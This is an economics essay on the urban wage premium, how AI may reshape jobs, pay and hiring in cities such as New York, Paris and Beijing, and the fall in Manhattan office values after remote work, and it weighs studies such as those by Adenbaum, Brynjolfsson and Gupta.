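The American premium was probably much larger in the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Urban Wage Premium in Historical Perspective*, Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023) estimated it for each decade from 1940, using census data on men aged 25 to 65. They could not study movers because the census does not follow people over time. They assumed that whatever draws educated people to a place also draws people with abilities that the census cannot record. Under that assumption, the average education, age and family status of a city's residents can stand in for those abilities.

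| Year | Raw pay gap between urban and other areas | Corrected urban premium | Men with a degree, urban areas | Men with a degree, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 31.6% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| 1950 | 21.9% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 1960 | 23.6% | 13.4% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| 1970 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| 1980 | 19.9% | 7.7% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| 1990 | 25.6% | about 5% | 31.1% | 19.6% |
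| 2000 | 31.4% | about 5% | 33.4% | 19.8% |
| 2010 | 30.1% | about 5% | 36.4% | 22.2% |

The raw gap was almost as wide in 2010 as in 1940, but the corrected premium fell by more than half over that period, while graduates became far more concentrated in cities. Without the correction, the premium looks permanent. Boustan, Bunten and Hearey (2013), in *Urbanization in the United States, 1800-2000*, put it between 15 and 40 percent throughout the two centuries.

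The corrected figures are less certain than they look in the table. The abstract of the paper by Butts and colleagues gives a premium of only about 12 percent for 1940 and 1950. Also, if educated people make their neighbours more productive, correcting for average education removes a real benefit of cities along with the sorting. Part of the apparent fall in the premium could then come from removing a knowledge spillover that grew as graduates gathered in cities. But Butts and colleagues' estimates for the years since 1980 are close to those from studies that followed movers.

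City budgets depend on the raw wage gap, so losing a 5 percent premium would cost a city far less than losing the highly paid workers who account for the rest of the gap.

The big-city premium for workers without degrees fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, according to David Autor's *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019). Large cities used to offer these workers specialised jobs with mid-level pay. As those jobs disappeared, often because of new technology, the workers moved into low-paid jobs that need only general skills. Average pay in large cities stayed high because graduates there did well. If AI displaced junior lawyers and analysts in the same way, high average pay would depend on only the smaller group of senior experts.

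Remote work may have lowered the premium further. Liu and Su compared wages in online job advertisements from 2018 to May 2022 and concluded that working from home had reduced the premium, according to the magazine City Journal. Advertised wages can differ from wages paid, and they cover only new jobs.

### Firms and coworkers in French pay records

Adenbaum and colleagues tested Marshall's idea that people pick up skills just by being in a town. They compared the hourly wages of about 15 million private-sector workers in 2014 and 2015, in five steps, using the reports on each employee's pay that French employers file with the tax authorities.

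1. They predicted each worker's 2015 wage from the 2014 wage, plus an amount shared by everyone who works in the same commuting zone. This amount shows how much faster pay rises there.
2. They compared these amounts with the population of the 304 commuting zones. In a zone with twice as many people, hourly pay rose by about 17 cents more over the year.
3. They added an amount for each employer, so that the estimate in effect compares people who work for the same firm in different places.
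4. They added the pay of each person's coworkers, measuring separately how far the better-paid ones were above that person and how far the others were below. Someone with many better-paid coworkers presumably has more people to learn from.
5. They repeated the analysis for the 9 million people who stayed in the same job.

The table shows how much of the 17 cents is left after each adjustment.

| Adjusted for | All workers | People who kept the same job |
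|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 83% |
| Employer | 39% | 29% |
| Coworkers' pay | 27% | 17% |
| Employer and coworkers' pay | 21% | 6% |

Employers and coworkers together account for 79 percent of the wage growth premium. Faster job changes may explain much of the rest. When a zone's population doubles, the share of workers who change jobs in a year rises by about 2 percentage points, and people often get a raise when they change. Among people who kept the same job, accounting for employer and coworkers removes 94 percent of the original premium. After that adjustment, pay grows almost as fast in a small town as in Paris. Data on firms that moved, reported in a 2026 version of the paper by Carry and colleagues, also show that the kinds of employers in larger cities explain most of the faster wage growth there.

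The remaining 6 percent may not be zero. Adenbaum and colleagues call it statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 1 percent level, but it would be significant at the more common 5 percent level. The result also depends on how they measure coworkers and pay growth. Adjusting for coworkers removed 73 percent of the premium for all workers with their preferred measure, but only 42.5 percent when they used ordinary statistics such as the average and spread of pay in the firm. When they measured growth as a percentage of pay instead of in euros, adjusting for employers and coworkers together removed only about a third of the premium. The premium was small to begin with on that measure, and what was left could have been due to chance.

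The study defines a team broadly, as everyone at the same workplace in the same one of six occupational groups, so an engineer, a lawyer and a financial manager at one site count as teammates. The typical worker has a team of 17, but some teams have hundreds of members, most of whom may never speak to each other. The data also end before the pandemic, so they cover a period when most colleagues still shared a building. Other economists, including Martellini and Hong, have found little sign that people change jobs faster in large cities.

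Adjusting for employers and coworkers does not show that cities are unimportant. Ambitious firms may go to Paris because it has the staff they need, and skilled people may go there because of the firms. A young worker who moves to Paris can still expect faster pay growth, because she is more likely to find a job with good colleagues. Adenbaum and colleagues say their results are compatible with a real effect of cities on wages, but the results mostly rule out a benefit that reaches people regardless of their employer and coworkers.

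### What sitting near colleagues adds

Coworkers may matter so much partly because people who sit together give each other more feedback. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers whose whole team sat in one building received about a fifth more written comments on their code than those whose teammates were split between the two. The difference largely disappeared when the offices closed in 2020, which suggests that it came from sitting together and not from the kind of people on each team.

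Engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code, and senior engineers' output fell the most because they spent more time helping others. A company under pressure to deliver this quarter might therefore prefer to keep its experts apart from its novices. Novices received less help when their teammates were only a few blocks away, even though everybody worked in the same city for the same firm. This fits the French finding that workers benefit from a large city mainly through their own workplace.

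Distance also seems to affect how teams produce new ideas. Lin, Frey and Wu, whose study of remote teams Goff cites, found that members who worked far apart tended to share technical tasks such as analysing data and were less likely to think up the research together. This may be why their teams made fewer breakthroughs. Researchers choose their collaborators, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of projects people take on at a distance. But we would expect this pattern if early ideas are hard to put in writing.

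### Where AI could affect the premium

The French, Spanish and American wage records all end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they can show where the premium came from but not how AI affects it. If Adenbaum and colleagues are right that neighbours contributed little to wages, a chatbot with a well-informed neighbour's knowledge would also make little difference to wages, but an assistant that does what a good colleague does could affect them much more.

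AI could plausibly provide some of the help that colleagues give each other. It can comment on code at any hour, while a senior engineer who does so has less time for their own work. If small firms everywhere could buy this help cheaply, the wage growth premium would shrink even if no one left the city. If the best assistants instead depended on the private records of large firms, as the one in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study did, the firms with the best staff, most of which are in large cities, would pull further ahead.

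Novices can learn from colleagues only if they are hired, and there are signs that entry-level hiring has begun to fall in work that AI can do. A city would lose little revenue at first, because novices pay little tax, but it would later lose the tax on the higher wages they would have earned with experience. Fewer openings would also slow the job changes that seem to explain part of the faster wage growth in big French cities.

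AI might also make it easier for employers to leave big cities. Carry and colleagues found that high-paying firms tend to move to places that already have many highly paid workers, so a large supply of skilled people is probably one of the main reasons such firms stay in expensive cities. Moving is costly partly because a firm has to replace about half its staff. A firm that uses AI for much of its work would have fewer people to replace and less need for a large local supply of skilled workers. By Carry and colleagues' estimates, it could pay its remaining staff almost as much in its new location, and the city it left would lose the tax on the staff's wages and homes and on the firm's offices.

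## Jobs and pay in cities as office work is automated

American employers have replaced office workers with technology before, and they did it fastest in expensive cities. Bookkeepers, data entry clerks and administrative assistants do routine cognitive work, meaning office tasks that follow set rules. In 1990 these jobs made up a larger share of employment in expensive cities than in cheap ones, but by 2015 they made up a smaller share. *Inequality is an urban affair, and it's due to new tech* (Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, 2021) estimates that the share fell by about 4.5 percentage points more in the most expensive cities than in the cheapest. That difference equals a quarter of these jobs' share of national employment in 2015.

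One explanation for the difference is that high rents make staff more expensive in some cities, while software costs about the same everywhere. Records of hardware and software at more than 200,000 American workplaces in 2015 fit this explanation. Workplaces in the cities with the highest rents spent over 50 percent more on information technology (IT) per worker than those in places like Janesville, Wisconsin.

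Technology spending could also be high in expensive cities because banks and software firms, which buy a lot of technology anyway, happen to be there. To separate the causes, Eeckhout and his coauthors built a model of the whole economy, published in final form in January 2026. Workers in the model choose a city and an occupation based on wages, housing costs and their own tastes. Firms choose how much technology and how many workers of each kind to use, given local prices. The researchers used the model to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm raises its technology per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of technology. According to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), the elasticity is 2.5 for routine cognitive workers and 0.87 for non-routine ones such as scientists and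 engineers.

If the elasticity of wages with respect to city size is 0.05, wages are 26 percent higher in a city of 10 million than in a city of 100,000. If technology costs the same in both cities and other things are equal, a firm in the larger city would use about 1.8 times as much technology per clerk as a firm in the smaller one (1.26^2.5), but only 1.2 times as much per engineer (1.26^0.87). Compared with the firm in the smaller city, it would put a larger share of its spending on clerical work into technology, while engineers' pay would take a slightly larger share of what it spends on engineers and their equipment.

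Eeckhout and his coauthors then ran the model as if IT prices had stayed at their 1990 level instead of falling by 65 percent. The comparison suggests that cheaper IT caused about 30 percent of the extra decline in routine cognitive jobs in expensive cities. An earlier version, *IT and Urban Polarization* (Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, 2021), also attributed half of the widening pay gap between routine and non-routine office jobs to cheaper IT.

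Hedtrich expects the same mechanism to apply to AI, whose effects "should be particularly pronounced in expensive cities". The argument about prices applies well to AI, because an AI subscription also costs the same everywhere. But the earlier wave did not make expensive cities poorer. They lost clerks and gained well-paid people whose work the technology complemented, and the wage gap between cities stayed about the same. Whether AI has a similar result depends on which elasticity applies to analysts, programmers and junior lawyers, and estimates from technology in use before 2015 cannot establish that. If the elasticity is now closer to 2.5, expensive cities would be the first to lose some of their best-paid jobs.

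Some evidence suggests that AI reduced local employment even before chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* compares American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020 and finds that employment fell in zones more exposed to AI, which it measures by local job growth in AI-related professions. A booming zone might hire more AI specialists for unrelated reasons, so the study predicts each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and how much AI those industries were adopting nationally.

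### Which cities have the most exposed jobs

Most maps of AI exposure start from occupations. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, took ratings of how many tasks in each occupation a language model could do or speed up, then weighted them by how many people in each area do that job. *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* estimates that AI could change at least half of the tasks of 43 percent of workers in San Jose, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, are also near the top, while Toledo and Fort Wayne have much lower exposure.

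Typical places differ less, with average exposure of 35 percent in highly urban counties and 30 percent in rural ones. If one in ten exposed jobs disappeared everywhere, San Jose would lose 4.3 percent of its jobs and the average rural county 3 percent. San Jose would lose a larger share of its income than of its jobs, because higher-paid jobs are generally more exposed.

Brookings warns that the jobs counted as exposed to AI include those it makes more productive as well as those it replaces. The Philadelphia Fed's *Occupational exposure to generative AI in the Third Federal Reserve District* (2025) notes that job losses will also depend on how many firms adopt AI and how many new jobs it creates. Estimates of which places are most exposed can change quickly too. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* describes a 2019 forecast that automation would hit rural areas hardest, because routine tasks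 seemed easiest to automate. Generative AI overturned that forecast within a few years.

A map based on patents picks out different places. *AI and the economic divide* (2025), by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, matched 24,758 American AI patents filed between 2015 and 2022 to 17,879 descriptions of work tasks. Centres of creative and technical work scored high, but so did metropolitan areas that depend on one industry. Heller, in *Yes, AI will reshape American cities, but not equally*, cites Dalton, Georgia (carpets), Columbus, Indiana (cars), and Rochester, Minnesota (health care). New York, Seattle and San Francisco also face disruption, but Daniele Quercia's team at Bell Labs expects them to adapt better because workers there have more employers to turn to.

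The patents cover many kinds of AI, most of them from before ChatGPT, so a measure based on them can identify factory towns that a rating of chatbots would miss. Quercia's point about diversity repeats Marshall's view that a town with several industries is safer. This makes sense when one industry fails, but it is less reassuring about generative AI, because much of the work at New York's law firms, banks, publishers, consultancies and advertising agencies is reading, writing and analysis. A paralegal who loses her job may find that banks have also stopped hiring people to summarise documents.

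*Follow the money* uses AI startups to measure exposure. San Jose again has the highest score, followed by places such as San Francisco, Boston, Washington, Austin and Miami. The manufacturing areas of the Midwest score low. Silicon Valley scores high under all of these methods, but the results for towns like Columbus vary with the method used.

Tufts University's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) uses jobs' exposure to AI to estimate how many could be lost. It projects that AI will put 9.3 million American jobs at risk over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The projected losses are 18 percent of jobs in the information industry and 16 percent in both finance and professional services. Silicon Valley has the highest projected rate of job loss of any major metropolitan area, and smaller university cities such as Durham, Boulder and Ann Arbor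 also rank among the 25 most at risk. These are gross losses, which leave out any jobs that AI creates, so a city could lose all the projected jobs and still end up with more jobs than it has now.

Actual use of AI does not closely match the exposure maps. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) uses a federal survey of businesses to show that firms in San Francisco, Seattle and Miami lead in AI use, while growth is slower in New York, Chicago and Atlanta. New York is one of the most expensive US cities, so high wages and rents do not seem to be enough to make firms adopt AI early. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that people in Washington, D.C. used the Claude chatbot 3.82 times as much as the city's population would predict. Utah, a much less obvious centre of knowledge work, was close behind at 3.78 times.

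### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records give the most up-to-date picture of what has happened to jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent.

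Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment among those aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew about as much as in any other group.

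The shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, since they did not become more likely to leave their employers. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. Employment of young workers was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude as an assistant.

Much of the shortfall in young workers' employment may have causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the difference, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15.2 points. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree cut it by about half, to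 9.1 points. With all three adjustments it was 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Demand for new graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or the adjustment for degrees may hide a real effect, because AI does the kind of work that people learn to do at university.

Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and have declined since. They argue that rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. They also found that advertisements for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with an effect on junior workers alone, although firms can advertise a job without filling it.

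Government records lend more support to an effect of AI. *You're (not) Hired*, a paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that job gains for early-career workers dropped suddenly at ChatGPT's release, relative to older workers in the same industries. Changes in interest rates could explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025.

Remote work may be one of those causes. FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* reports research by three economists who argue that employers avoid hiring new graduates for remote jobs because it is harder to train them at a distance. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025. The argument fits the finding that novice engineers get less help when their teammates are in another building. If the economists are right,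 the shortfall is partly a problem of empty offices, which a city could do more about than AI. However, the payroll data suggest that remote work explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Even if AI caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points in job growth, the immediate cost to cities would be small, and most of the lost tax would come later. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the people in the ADP data, and 57 percent of them held exposed jobs in 2022. The gap therefore comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs, and these are among the lower-paid ones.

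Brynjolfsson and his coauthors compare occupations across the country, so they do not show whether hiring fell more in New York than in Tulsa. The firms they study are larger than average and have more exposed workers. National surveys show a smaller shortfall.

### Lower pay without fewer jobs

Pay may be falling even where employment is not. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) covers finance, information, real estate, and professional and business services, the industries whose jobs economists call office-using employment. It uses government wage data from 2018 to 2025 to compare occupations within the same industry that differ in their exposure to generative AI. By 2025, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to one at the 10th percentile, with no detectable change in employment. Before 2022, pay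 in more exposed occupations had not clearly diverged from pay in less exposed ones, which makes an effect of AI more plausible.

The change was larger in new jobs. Using data on online résumés, professional profiles and job advertisements up to June 2026, Azar and his coauthors found that the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall of 8.7 percent in advertised pay and 10.8 percent in starting pay. Starting pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior positions. The decline in junior positions affected people over 40 as well as recent graduates.

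Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found the opposite, that firms adjusted hiring and not base pay. The two results on employment are compatible, because a shortfall limited to people under 26 barely changes an occupation's total employment. The results on pay are harder to reconcile. Starting salaries may change before those of existing staff, which would explain part of the difference, but the government data include existing staff and also show a decline.

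*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) comes close to Azar's estimate. Its abstract, in Marginal Revolution, puts the wage effect of going from no exposure to full exposure at about 8 percent by 2026, and the estimate from the government data is also about 8 percent. The paper calculates that this explains roughly 28 percent of the fall in graduates' pay advantage over other workers since 2022, but it does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

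A fall in graduates' pay would narrow the pay gap between cities and other places even if it were the same everywhere. In 2010, 36 percent of men in American urban areas had a degree, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. If graduates earned 70 percent more than other workers and their pay fell by 5 percent everywhere, average pay would drop by about 2.5 percent in urban areas and 1.6 percent elsewhere. The difference is modest, and the urban wage premium, meaning the extra pay that similar workers earn in cities, would not change.

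A decline in job changes could have a larger effect on big cities. Azar and his coauthors found that the rate of moving straight from one job to another fell by 2.8 percentage points with exposure, more than a quarter of its level before ChatGPT. Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to leave a low-paying employer, which suggests they had fewer alternatives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) used government surveys and also found larger declines in job-switching among highly exposed workers.

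Job changes seem to explain part of the faster pay growth in large French cities. A young analyst in Paris gains from having dozens of possible employers only if some of them are hiring. If AI has made them more cautious about hiring, Paris's advantage in pay growth could shrink even if she learns as much at work as before. The American studies cover all places together, so they cannot show whether job-switching has declined more in large cities.

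The consultancy Oxford Economics reports in *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros* that New York, San Francisco and Seattle lead the country in GDP growth while their job gains lag behind. It also says that immigration and demographic change affect jobs more than AI does in the short term.

These American wage and job estimates share a weakness with the exposure maps. Brookings, Azar's team and Brynjolfsson's team all rely mainly on ratings that researchers made in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Those ratings may be a poor guide to which jobs newer systems can do, although Brynjolfsson's team found similar patterns with several other measures.

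### Falling pay in central Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, is the most detailed study of AI and pay inside a city. The researchers collected almost 5 million job advertisements posted between 2018 and 2024, placed each one in a neighbourhood, and matched it to one of 1,605 standard occupations. They checked 500 of these matches by hand and found more than 93 percent correct. Five AI models then rated how exposed each occupation was to AI, and each neighbourhood's exposure score was the average rating of the jobs advertised there.

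The jobs in Beijing most exposed to AI were in the technology district of Zhongguancun, Financial Street and the central business district, and they stayed there after ChatGPT's release. Exposure also rose in the secondary centre that the government is building outside the core, but not in the outer suburbs. Advertised pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021 and later fell to 13,673 yuan a month (about $1,900), while pay in the least exposed ones held fairly steady.

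To test whether AI caused the decline, the researchers fixed each neighbourhood's exposure at its 2018 level, so that later changes in local hiring could not affect it. They compared pay across 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after ChatGPT, adjusting for permanent differences between neighbourhoods and for changes affecting the whole city. Advertised pay fell by about 13 percent in neighbourhoods one standard deviation above average exposure, relative to those with average exposure. The table gives estimates for individual years, relative to 2022.

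| Year | Difference in advertised pay per standard deviation of exposure | Probability of a difference at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +7% | 46% |
| 2021 | +2% | 77% |
| 2022 | 0 (comparison year) | – |
| 2023 | −18% | 3% |
| 2024 | −10% | 12% |

The 2023 decline is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2024 decline is smaller and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers suggest that workers had begun to adapt. Or something temporary may have depressed pay in 2023.

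The comparison also assumes that exposed and unexposed neighbourhoods were following the same path before ChatGPT. The study's advertisements go back to 2018, but it checks this assumption only by comparing 2020 and 2021, which include the pandemic, with 2022. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, but they fall from 7 percent in 2020 to 2 percent in 2021 and zero in 2022, as we would expect if pay in the exposed neighbourhoods was already slipping.

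In 2021 the Chinese government tightened its regulation of technology companies, which could also have lowered pay in the exposed neighbourhoods, where many of them have offices. The researchers adjusted for this using the share of each neighbourhood's 2018 job advertisements that came from the software industry, and made similar adjustments for the pandemic and the property slump. The estimated fall in pay grew slightly, to 14 percent. That is mildly reassuring, but this share is a rough measure of a crackdown that affected some companies much more than others. Software jobs are also among the most exposed, which makes the effects of AI and regulation hard to separate.

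The researchers also tried a second method, which predicts each neighbourhood's exposure from its 2018 mix of industries. With it, they estimated that pay fell by 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, or about 35 percent. They describe this as close to their main result, but it is almost three times as large on the logarithmic scale. The method also failed their check that pay in the neighbourhoods had moved together before ChatGPT, so it adds little support for the main result.

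In another test, they reassigned the exposure scores to neighbourhoods at random 500 times, and only two of these shuffles produced a stronger result than the real scores did. The real result is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test can't rule out that a crackdown on companies in the same neighbourhoods caused it.

The researchers attribute the fall in pay to easier work and more competition for jobs, but some of their regression estimates for these explanations are implausible. One implies that pay is more than five times as high in neighbourhoods with one standard deviation more education. When they repeated the tests with the before-and-after design, they found no statistically significant support for either explanation.

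Another study of China, *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026), found that AI raised pay. It linked 1.6 million job advertisements to household surveys and found that wages were 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher for every 1,000 additional advertisements for AI-related work in a city. The wage data end in 2022, and the advertisements measure demand for people with AI skills, not how much of other people's work AI can do. A city could therefore benefit from hiring AI engineers but later be harmed if the systems they build automate other jobs.

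If the Beijing result held up elsewhere, a city that taxes wages could lose revenue while its business district looked as busy as ever.

### Testing the big-city premium directly

None of these studies tests, as Goff proposed, whether the big-city premium has shrunk most for young workers in exposed occupations, and as of December 2026 no published paper appears to have done so. In a regression on individual wages, the answer would be the size of θ in a term such as

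θ × log(city population) × young × AI exposure × after 2022

where "young" and "after 2022" are each 1 or 0, alongside terms for every simpler combination of these factors. A negative θ would mean that the premium had fallen most for young people in the jobs that AI can do.

Azar and his coauthors already have most of the data for this test. Their résumé records include each worker's employer, occupation, metropolitan area and age group, and run to June 2026. But their regressions adjust for anything that changes across a whole metropolitan area in a given year, and estimate one average effect of exposure for all areas. To run the test, they would have to let that effect vary with city size and workers' age.

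The starting wages in these records are partly estimated from the job's title, employer and location. If the estimation method builds in higher pay for New York, it could carry the old premium into the new figures. Advertised pay avoids this problem but covers fewer jobs. The change in the big-city premium may also be small. If the elasticity of pay with respect to city size fell by 0.01 for young workers in exposed jobs, their pay in a city ten times larger would drop by only 2.3 percent relative to the smaller one, about half the effect that Azar and his coauthors found for exposure itself.

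The test would have to count jobs as well as compare wages. Suppose a Manhattan bank that used to hire 100 graduates a year now hires only the 60 most able. Their average pay might stay the same or rise, and the big-city wage premium would not appear to have shrunk, even though 40 people a year who would once have started their careers in New York were working elsewhere.

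## Office buildings after remote work

If employers hire fewer analysts and paralegals, they will eventually rent less office space. Remote work has already shown what happens to office buildings when tenants need less space. Attendance at New York's offices fell to about 10 percent of its 2019 level in March 2020, and by July 2024 it had recovered to only about half. Office-using employment recovered much faster, and by early 2024 it was well above its pre-pandemic level in the United States, according to an essay in Vital City. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it changed where people work while their jobs and pay mostly stayed the same.

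### Valuing buildings from their leases

Few office buildings were sold after 2019, and those were not typical, so sale prices could not show how much value the rest had lost. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, instead estimated the loss from leases in 105 American office markets up to December 2023, using data from a platform where property brokers exchange lease terms. Arpit Gupta is the same economist who expects New York to come out ahead in the AI age.

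Gupta and colleagues found that the yearly rent due under existing leases fell by 15 percent after inflation, from $91 billion in December 2019 to $77 billion four years later. Two-thirds of the drop came from tenants leasing less space and the rest from lower rents. The drop looks mild for half-empty buildings because only 44 percent of the space under lease at the end of 2019 came up for renewal in those four years, and nearly all the other tenants kept paying for space they hardly used. If those tenants eventually cut back as much as the ones whose leases came up, rent would end up about 34 percent lower than in 2019 (0.1528 / 0.4447).

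The full model calculates year by year instead of using this shortcut. About 14 percent of New York's leases expire each year. In an ordinary economic expansion, tenants in the model renew 85 percent of the expiring space, new tenants take 18 percent of the vacant space, and rents on new leases rise by 6 percent a year. While firms adjust to remote work, tenants renew only 45 percent, new tenants take 9 percent, and rents fall by 2 percent a year. The researchers chose the renewal rates to make the model reproduce the share of New York's office space under lease, rather than observing them directly.

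They then subtracted running costs and discounted the remaining income, since a dollar of rent in 2030 is worth less than a dollar today. They based the discount rate on past returns on shares and government bills. The rate is higher for income that falls in recessions, as office income does, because investors dislike losing money when everything else is also doing badly.

The estimated fall in New York office values depends on how long investors expected the adjustment to remote work to last. The researchers estimated this from the share prices of three companies that own New York offices. The shares lost 36 percent in 2020, equivalent to a 23 percent fall in the value of the companies' buildings. The model reproduces this fall if investors expected the adjustment to take about eight years. However, share prices in 2020 also reflected fear of the virus and the recession. If investors expected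 the adjustment to take four years, the estimated fall in New York office values in 2020 would be 40 percent instead of 47 percent.

### Why value falls further than rent

A small example shows why a modest loss of rent can destroy much more value. The required yield is the yearly net income that investors want for each dollar they pay for a building. It equals the return they require minus the growth they expect in the income, so the value is

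V = net income / (R − G)

where R is the required return and G is the expected growth rate. If investors want 8 percent and expect growth of 2 percent, the required yield is 6 percent. If they come to expect growth of only 1 percent, it rises to 7 percent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rent | 100 | 85 | −15% |
| Running costs | 45 | 45 | none |
| Net income | 55 | 40 | −27% |
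| Required yield | 6% | 7% | +1 point |
| Value of the building | 917 | 571 | −38% |

The owner still has to insure, heat and repair the building, so a 15 percent loss of rent becomes a 27 percent loss of net income. The higher yield then cuts the remaining value by another 14 percent. If the rent fell because some floors were empty, the owner would save a little on cleaning and electricity. In the model, slightly more than half of running costs fall with occupancy, so the building would lose about 32 percent of its value in that case.

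Debt makes this worse for the owner. Before 2020, owners typically borrowed about 65 percent of an office building's value and repaid little until the loan came due. The loan in this example would be 596, which is more than the building is now worth. A new loan at 65 percent of the current value would be only 371, so the owner would have to find the other 225 or give up the building.

In the model of New York, the required yield rises only from 5.8 percent in 2019 to about 6.2 percent in the long run. Most of the estimated loss therefore comes from lower income, because rents fall and tenants take less space.

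### What the model estimates

The table shows the average of many simulated futures. Top-quality buildings are those under five years old or with rents in the top tenth for their area.

| Office buildings | Change in value, 2019 to 2020 | Change in value, 2019 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, all | −47% | −46% |
| New York, top quality | −27% | −13% |
| New York, all others | −64% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −65% | −63% |
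| Charlotte, North Carolina | −21% | −15% |

Gupta and colleagues estimate that American office buildings lost $556.8 billion, or 41 percent of their value, between 2019 and 2023. This estimate is less certain than the one for New York because they ran the full model for only three cities. For the others, they combined each city's fall in rent with New York's change in the ratio of value to rent. Their lease records also cover only about half of the country's office space, so they scaled up the losses to account for the rest. In San Jose, where the records cover 14 percent of the space, a measured loss of $4.5 billion became $32 billion, the second largest in the country.

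The estimated long-run loss for New York grew as the researchers revised the paper. The first version, in 2022, projected a loss of 28 percent by 2029, according to The Real Deal (2024). Later in 2022, the working paper by Gupta and colleagues estimated a fall of 45 percent in 2020 and 39 percent in the longer run, with a national loss of $453 billion. The long-run figure rose to 44 percent by 2023 and 46 percent in the published article. The estimate for 2020 hardly changed between the working paper and the published article, so the main difference is that the researchers stopped expecting even a partial recovery. The headline figures had already appeared in an October 2024 draft that used lease data up to December 2023, so they don't reflect what has happened in Manhattan since then.

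### Manhattan's recovery

In June 2023, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, published several scenarios for the property tax that Manhattan's office buildings would owe, ranging from a "doomsday" decline to steady growth. The Comptroller's *NYC's Office Market* (2025) finds that the tax followed the optimistic scenario closely in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the availability rate, the share of space on offer to new tenants, fell from 18 to 14 percent in Manhattan's main business districts, while the national rate barely changed.

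Leasing then stayed strong. Tenants leased 32.3 million square feet in Manhattan in 2025, 37 percent more than the year before, according to *Figures* (2026) from the large property broker CBRE. Leasing in the first eight months of 2026 was slightly below the same period of 2025, but the availability rate was down to 13.7 percent, from about 18.5 percent at the end of 2024 (CBRE, *Manhattan Office Figures September 2026*, 2026). Leasing in October was 25 percent higher than a year earlier (Hallum, *Manhattan Office Leasing Jumped 54% Month-Over-Month in October*, 2026).

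Manhattan office rents are still well below their pre-pandemic level after inflation. The average asking rent was $78.03 per square foot in the second quarter of 2026, against $79.47 in March 2020, as Cryan (2026) reported in *Tightening office market pushes Manhattan rents higher*. Prices overall rose by more than a quarter in that time, so the real rent was still almost a quarter lower. The Comptroller's figures, from a different data company, show a larger drop of 16 percent between 2019 and late 2025, or nearly 35 percent after inflation. Asking rents cover only the space on offer at the time and leave out concessions such as free months.

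Newer buildings account for much of the recovery. Occupied space grew in the best-rated buildings in each of the four fiscal years before the Comptroller's review, while it shrank in lower-rated buildings. Developers also added many top-rated towers between 2019 and 2024, so the total value of the city's offices could rise while lower-rated buildings lost tenants. The valuation study had predicted that older buildings would do worst, but not that the total would rise. About 75 million square feet of lower-rated space in the main business districts was available in October 2025. The Comptroller expects conversions and renovations to remove about 1.6 million square feet a year. At that rate, clearing the surplus would take more than 40 years without new demand.

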